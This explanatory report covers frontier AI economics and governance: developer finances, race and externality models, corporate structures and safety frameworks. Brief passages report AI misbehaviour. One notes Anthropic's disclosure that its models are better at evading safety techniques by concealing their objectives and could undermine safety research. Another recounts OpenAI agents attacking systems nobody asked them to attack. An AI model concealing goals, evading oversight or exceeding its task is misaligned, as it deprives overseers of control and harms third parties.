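# How governments try to reconcile profit from frontier AI with public safety

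## Frontier AI as a business and as a public danger

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A single general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract, summarise medical research and carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Training is slow and expensive because thousands of chips must run for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model until it does these things well. Governments care about frontier models because some of the skills customers pay for could also do great damage. A model that can find and repair faults in a bank's software can also find faults for a thief to exploit. The developer earns the revenue from that skill, but much of the damage would fall on people who were never its customers.

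The most capable models change over time, but a rule needs a fixed criterion. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, models above 10^25 are presumed to be subject to extra duties. The threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computation a model will need before training starts. But the amount of computation doesn't measure danger, and better methods let later models reach the same ability with less of it.

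The alternative is to define models by what they can do. President Biden's order on AI, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used a definition that covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, defines a covered frontier model as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Such definitions are tied more directly to the danger, but nobody can apply them with confidence before testing the model.

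In September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In federal documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" therefore usually means AI of any kind, though elsewhere it typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using the old term.

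### The companies and their money

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build the best-known American models and compete with DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. The five American companies and the chip maker Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business, so they depend on revenue from their models and on loans and investment. Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public in November 2026, which makes it the easiest of the group to examine.

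Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. In the first half of 2026, these customers brought in $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue, about 80%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). An S-1 is the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares. About 250 Anthropic customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI grew by selling ChatGPT to individuals, but its president said in November that businesses now account for most of its sales, and it has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore,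 2026).

The most recent figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. Revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) traces most of that to an accounting charge. The company's convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, had risen in value, which shows little about whether selling AI is profitable.

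The press learned OpenAI's results for the same quarter from investors. Dina (2026) compares them with Anthropic's in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

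A margin of −109% means OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. An "adjusted" figure leaves out some costs; Anthropic's excludes share-based pay and the charitable charges. Anthropic also counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the gap in revenue may be narrower than it looks.

### Why early revenue is worth so much

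Anthropic's quarterly loss is small compared with its signed spending commitments, which totaled about $895.4 billion by the November filing, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. At the latest quarter's rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year. Payments between October 2027 and December 2030 average about $116 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by about 70% to cover them, with nothing left for salaries.

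Under these commitments, Anthropic owes much of the money however little its customers use its services, as Kahn points out, but many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company sums up its position in the S-1: "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

The low cost of serving customers also gives developers a reason to release models quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Most of the expense comes before a model has earned anything, so a developer that holds back a finished model for a month saves very little and loses most of the sales the model would have added.

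A company that delays a model by a month cannot count on earning the lost revenue later, because prices will probably be lower by then and a rival may have a better model. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI's recovery was due in part to what Dina, citing Bloomberg, calls aggressive price cuts.

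Older models keep selling while a new one is delayed, so a month's delay costs only the extra revenue the new model would have brought, not a full month's revenue (about $5.7 billion at Anthropic's recent rate). The reported accounts do not separate out that extra revenue. Anthropic is also not short of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues from a close reading of the original filing that the company has spent very little of what it has raised. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, twice what falls due in the following year. It then announced on 18 November that it was selling 956 million shares at $83 each, which comes to about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

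Anthropic therefore does not need to rush out a model to pay next year's bills. The pressure comes from payments due after 2027 and from shareholders. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is roughly 22 times its revenue at the third-quarter rate, a price investors would pay only if they expected the business to grow. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst quoted by MarketWatch, thought his estimate of the company's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if spending on AI resources before 2031 passed $600 billion and revenue failed to keep up. That drop of about a tenth would be painful but not ruinous. OpenAI is more exposed, since its sales do not cover its costs and it must keep persuading investors to make up the difference. In late September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion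 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

### Four dangers

Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in words that Basu quotes from a leaked draft of the prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the published version plays the danger down. Recent laws, orders and company policies are more specific, and four dangers recur in them:

- Cyberattack: a model finds weaknesses in software and exploits them, faster and against more targets than human attackers could manage.
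- Biological and chemical weapons: a model gives people without expert training the help they would need to make or obtain one.
- Loss of control: a model deceives or evades the people who are supposed to supervise it.
- AI that speeds up AI research: models do so much of the work of building their successors that abilities grow faster than anyone can test them or prepare for them.

The first three already appear in the definition that the Executive Office of the President adopted in 2023, which also named radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth, faster AI research, has become a priority more recently. Unlike cyberattacks or nerve agents, which no developer sells, it is something every developer wants. Mowshowitz reads it as the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Rijo noticed that Anthropic also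 wrote in the November amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Eight days later, the company announced that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

### What binds a company and what does not

The instruments that governments have tried differ in legal force, and news reports often blur the differences.

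A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It can impose duties directly on companies and set penalties for violations. California and New York have statutes on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act has similar force across its member states. In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call preemption, but a president cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone.

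An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies on how to use powers and money they already have. It cannot by itself create most duties for private companies. In the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), for example, Trump addressed his instructions to cabinet secretaries, agency heads and federal committees, and described developers as parties who "would be able to" cooperate. An order can impose duties on companies where Congress has already given the president that power, as when Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the reporting duties in his 2023 order. The next president can cancel an order on the first day in office.

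Trump called the voluntary September 2026 accord "morally binding", but no regulator can fine a company for breaking a moral obligation. Voluntary commitments can sometimes have legal effect, because a company that misleads customers or investors about its safety practices may face a claim for deception. Such a claim requires a separate law and someone willing to sue.

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something, such as how to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Companies can generally ignore it until a statute, a government contract or an insurer requires them to follow it. A court may also consider a standard when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

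### The public bodies

Two American security agencies play a large part in the current arrangements. The National Security Agency (NSA), the defence department's electronic intelligence agency, also protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Under the June 2026 order, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of services such as hospitals and power grids. CISA can issue binding security directives to federal agencies, but it has no general power to issue them to AI developers.

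The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is a measurement laboratory rather than a regulator. Its AI topic page, now named *Super intelligence* (2017), lists research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards among NIST's work. NIST includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers.

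Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work with a larger research programme and also depends on developers for access. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under those rules, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer.

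### Main turns in US policy

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes it.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order on state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

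## Why what pays a company can endanger the public

The main argument for government action on frontier AI does not need anyone at the companies to be reckless. It has four premises:

1. A company earns more from a model by releasing it earlier.
2. Some releases carry a small chance of very large harm.
3. The company would bear only part of that harm.
4. Rivals take business from a company that waits.

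If all four premises are true, a sensible, well-run company will release some models too early for everyone else's good. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make AI's risks more acute. In such a race, each company cuts its safety effort because it fears losing ground to rivals that cut theirs. But there are serious objections to every premise, and some of them partly succeed.

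### A release that pays the developer and not the public

An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Factory smoke is the textbook example of a harmful one. Releasing an AI model has both harmful and beneficial externalities. Users often get more value from the model than they pay for, and people who have never used it may suffer if someone uses it against them.

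In an example with invented figures, releasing a model would earn its developer $0.5 billion and give users another $1 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. The release also carries a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear at most $20 billion. The developer's expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, which is less than the $0.5 billion it would earn, so it releases the model. Society's expected loss is 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, which is more than the total benefit of $1.5 billion, so society would be better off without the release.

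The two calculations conflict only when the chance of disaster is between 0.75% and 2.5%. In that range, the developer gains from the release but society does not. Below it, everyone should want the release, and above it the developer would hold the model back for its own sake.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives a general condition for a company without rivals. The company's interests match society's when the ratio of the harm it escapes to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of its users' benefit to its profit. In the example, the developer escapes $180 billion of harm and pays for $20 billion, a ratio of 9, while its users' benefit is only twice its profit. The ratios would match if the developer stood to lose about $67 billion. If it stood to lose the whole $200 billion, it would be too cautious, refusing any release with more than a 0.25% chance of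 disaster, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only a third of the benefit.

Developers usually decide when to release a model rather than whether to release it. Suppose that a few more weeks of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, but the delay would cost the developer and its users a quarter of their gains. The developer's expected profit after possible losses would fall from $0.3 billion to $0.275 billion, so it would skip the tests. With the tests, society's expected result would go from a loss of $0.5 billion to a gain of $0.125 billion. Skipping them would therefore raise the developer's expected profit by $25 million and leave society $625 million worse off in expectation.

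### How well the example fits real companies

Early release can bring more than a few weeks of extra sales. Choi and colleagues point out that users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its next model, that a coding model speeds up its developer's research, and that customers who have built their work around one assistant find it hard to switch. Customers don't look very locked in at the moment, since many of Anthropic's business customers can leave with little or no notice. The research advantage doesn't require a release, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Early release is therefore worth something, but perhaps less than talk of winning and losing the AI race implies. Some of the commercial pressure is to develop models faster, and a rule that covered only release dates would not address it.

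Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of disaster. Amodei's September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His fear does not establish how likely that is. If the chance of disaster in the example were 0.1%, the expected harm would be $0.2 billion and society should welcome the release. But anyone who puts the chance below 0.75% needs grounds for doing so, and those are just as hard to find.

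A better objection is that the developer could bear a larger share of the harm. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, so its shareholders could lose far more than $20 billion, and in the example the developer stops making releases that harm society once it has $67 billion to lose. A company that valuable has good reason to be careful, but it is less certain that a disaster would cost it that money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. For example, someone who makes a poison with a chatbot's help is unlikely to reveal which chatbot they used. How much a court would make the developer pay for a stranger's actions depends on liability law. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so a large enough disaster would leave most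 of the harm with outsiders whatever the court decided.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known analysis of how competition affects safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

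A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

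*s* = μ / (*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). A high μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, so a team gains little by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

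| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity and a higher μ make the race safer in all three cases. Adding teams has a less consistent effect. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. At μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

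The finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous also depends partly on assuming that the smallest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes both assumptions for a race between two competitors. If a small lead only improves the odds of winning, competitors are often safer when they know each other's capability, because those who learn they are far apart compete less hard. If losers can cause disasters too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

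*Racing to the Precipice* models a race between AI teams and leaves out everyone else. A disaster is the worst outcome for the team that causes it, yet the teams still take risks. So even a company that had to bear all the harm from a disaster could still cut corners to beat its rivals. How far this applies to real companies depends on whether they are in a race with a single winner. So far they have sold successive models to customers who switch between companies, which is closer to a long series of small races, each with less at stake.

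### Can rivals slow down by themselves?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If companies want to slow down provided the others do, they lack coordination, and they may be able to achieve some of it without a government.

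In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when that would happen between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a slower fixed speed, *g*. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The number λ measures the danger of an all-out race.

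- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting slowdown is stable.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and slowing down are both stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, slowing down is stable and an all-out race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with λ = 0.9, in which two firms level with safety research would both do better by slowing down together. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing too. Racing therefore earns the leader about 1.5% more, which is enough to keep the race going.

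This result only partly supports trusting companies to restrain themselves, because the firms in the game respond only to the danger to their own profits. If a risk is large for the public but small for the firms, λ stays low and they race. Secrecy also lets a firm build a bigger lead by cheating, since it can develop a model internally for months before its rival finds out. In the middle range, a slowdown therefore lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot start again, learning of a rival's decision very slowly can lead both firms to continue until disaster strikes. But when trust is moderate, learning faster can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

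Economists disagree about what one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. With more firms, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off, because a rival's disaster would hit them anyway. Yet Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda explain in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too.

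Gan (2026) is more doubtful in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Rivals may slow down a little, or even speed up, depending on how large the prize for leading the market is compared with the rest of what they own. Gan calculates how long three companies would take to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They would take 18 months if they raced, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest, with a 6% chance.

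Gan also tries to separate two causes of the excess speed. Companies compete for the prize, and each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, while removing the second cause first lowers it to 33%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share drops to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. None of these figures is a forecast, and the calculation assumes that companies are racing rather than showing it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize at the strength that makes companies race at the assumed speed.

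A rival's early release can also give a company a reason to wait. Frontier models resemble one another, so if a rival's model proves safe in use, the company's own is more likely to be safe. Choi and colleagues find that when testing before release is unreliable and the models are very similar, companies may wait for someone else to go first, even when they would all gain by releasing at once. In their calculations, a race to the bottom gives way to excessive waiting as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. At still higher risk, no company releases, which is also what the companies would choose if they decided together.

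Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired volunteers choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They did find that players chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. That fits the fear of losing ground, but the researchers found this pattern only after their planned test had failed, and players in the game endangered only themselves.

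### When safety pays

Customers can also give AI companies a commercial reason to invest in safety. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and a business whose own customers will use an AI model wants it to be reliable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and takes business from the others, so competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The AI developer also gains, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it may still spend too little on safety, because part of the benefit goes to the agencies and their customers.

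Staff also put pressure on companies, and Amodei thinks this pressure is strong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy each other's safety practices because staff, customers or the public reward them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Companies can also adopt each other's published safety research, so one developer's work can make the whole industry's models safer.

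A company that expects a long future has reason to protect its reputation, because a single scandal could cost it more than a month's head start would earn. Together, these incentives explain why a profit-seeking company would employ safety researchers at all. Amodei does not claim that they are enough. He calls the race to the bottom "very real", admits that a company which leads in order to set an example also speeds up the field, and asks for legislation. His account of recruitment is also testimony about his own company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares. Incentives alone do not show how companies have actually behaved.

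Safety is most reliably profitable when the buyer suffers from a failure, can tell whose model caused it, and can switch to another developer. The travel agency meets all three conditions. If its chatbot misleads a customer, the agency hears about it within days. But if a stranger uses the same AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the agency loses nothing. It also could not have compared developers on this risk beforehand, because such an attack may never have happened before. The agency may even prefer a model with weaker safeguards if strong ones sometimes block harmless requests. Tsoy's findings do not extend to such an attack, because the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and deals only with lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce.

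Preventing harm to customers can also prevent harm to outsiders. Customers do not want an AI agent to delete their files, so they are pleased when a developer trains its agents to stay within their instructions, and the same training makes an agent less likely to attack an outsider. Customers therefore give developers some reason to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but much less reason to prevent people from using a model to make a biological weapon. Recruits and reporters might care about such misuse, but they can reward only what they can see, and they will notice a published safety policy more easily than a fault that another month of testing would have found.

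In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) argues for leaving most uses of AI alone and reserving government intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". That is sound advice for failures that hurt customers, since buyers and sellers have good reason to sort them out. It is harder to apply to a rare catastrophe, because the risk might not be proven until the catastrophe happens.

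### What waiting costs

Delay also harms people, often those who have no part in the decision. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the race model and takes the danger seriously, goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation when refusing it is also dangerous.

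Bostrom's simplest calculation supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which ended ageing would raise this to 1,400. Launching it now, instead of never, would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also counts only people already alive. Anyone who cares about later generations, who would never exist after an extinction, should accept much less risk.

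Bostrom finds that when waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longer if the starting risk is very high and safety research moves slowly, and close to zero if the starting risk is low. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop the new capability quickly and then pause briefly before putting it into full use. Holding back one frontier model for a day would lead to the 170,000 deaths only if it delayed every cure by a day, and doctors and scientists would still have the previous model in the meantime.

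## How far companies restrain themselves

Unilateral self-restraint means a company gives up speed or revenue for safety when no law requires it and no rival has promised to do the same. Frontier developers have two tools for this, corporate structure and safety frameworks. Corporate structure determines who appoints the directors and whose interests they must consider. A safety framework is a policy the developer sets for itself and publishes, tying levels of model capability to required safeguards.

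Outsiders can't easily tell how well either tool works, because caution is often good business. A company with no concern for the public would still fix a fault that frightened its customers. A decision is better evidence of motive if it cost the company money and nobody could have forced it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made decisions that seem to fit this description, but most could also be explained another way.

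### What the corporate structures can compel

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Directors of an ordinary company may have to accept a very high offer for the business. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken such doubts into account.

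Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Courts can do little to enforce this duty. Under Delaware's corporation law, directors meet it if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce the public purpose. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. The law therefore protects directors who put safety before profit but does very little to make them do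 so.

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. They cannot order a delay to a release they consider reckless, but they could try to stop it by electing directors who would replace the chief executive. The seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

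People who bought shares in November therefore own part of a company they cannot control. They cannot vote to make Anthropic hurry, so the founders could not blame shareholder votes if it did. But investors can sell their shares, and a falling price would make it harder to raise money for the computing payments due after 2027 and reduce the value of employees' shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the public benefit duty could lead some investors to value the stock at a discount. The duty is untested at this scale, because the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the glasses seller Warby Parker, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

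OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would disregard shareholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions. State officials can try to enforce this promise, which on paper is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who may weigh profit even in those decisions. However, most of the same people sat on both OpenAI boards at the time of the restructuring, so they would largely be overseeing themselves. Most of the Foundation's wealth is also tied up in OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's trustees would not lose money if Anthropic's shares fell.

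In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were hoping to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute, which wasn't about a particular model, showed that a board with full legal authority can still lose to the staff and investors it depends on, a problem Anthropic's trustees could also face.

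### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks that could cost buyers their money. Anthropic's description runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Lawyers have good reason to include every risk, because shareholders find it harder to sue over one they were told about.

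Some of the admissions are more useful because they concern Anthropic's ability to control its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes a growing share of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. If a model used inside the company were misaligned, pursuing aims its developers did not intend, it could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result.

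Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. Victims or taxpayers would then bear any losses the company couldn't pay itself.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. This is a fair criticism of the law, but Anthropic can hardly be faulted for following the disclosure rules. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so it has not had to make the same disclosures.

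### How a safety framework works

Under a safety framework, the developer names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then evaluates each new model against the threshold. If a model has reached it, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

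Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic wasn't sure the model had passed its threshold but could not rule it out. It therefore released the model with filters against dangerous biological questions and tighter security around the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy. The safeguards were ready in time, so the policy did not require Anthropic to keep the model off the market.

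A framework is hardest to follow when a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to pause training in that case. Pausing could be very expensive if rivals did not pause too, and developers have since written exceptions for when rivals continue.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its safety policy that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind wrote in its own framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI added an exception to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, under which it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised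 to first confirm that the level of danger had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

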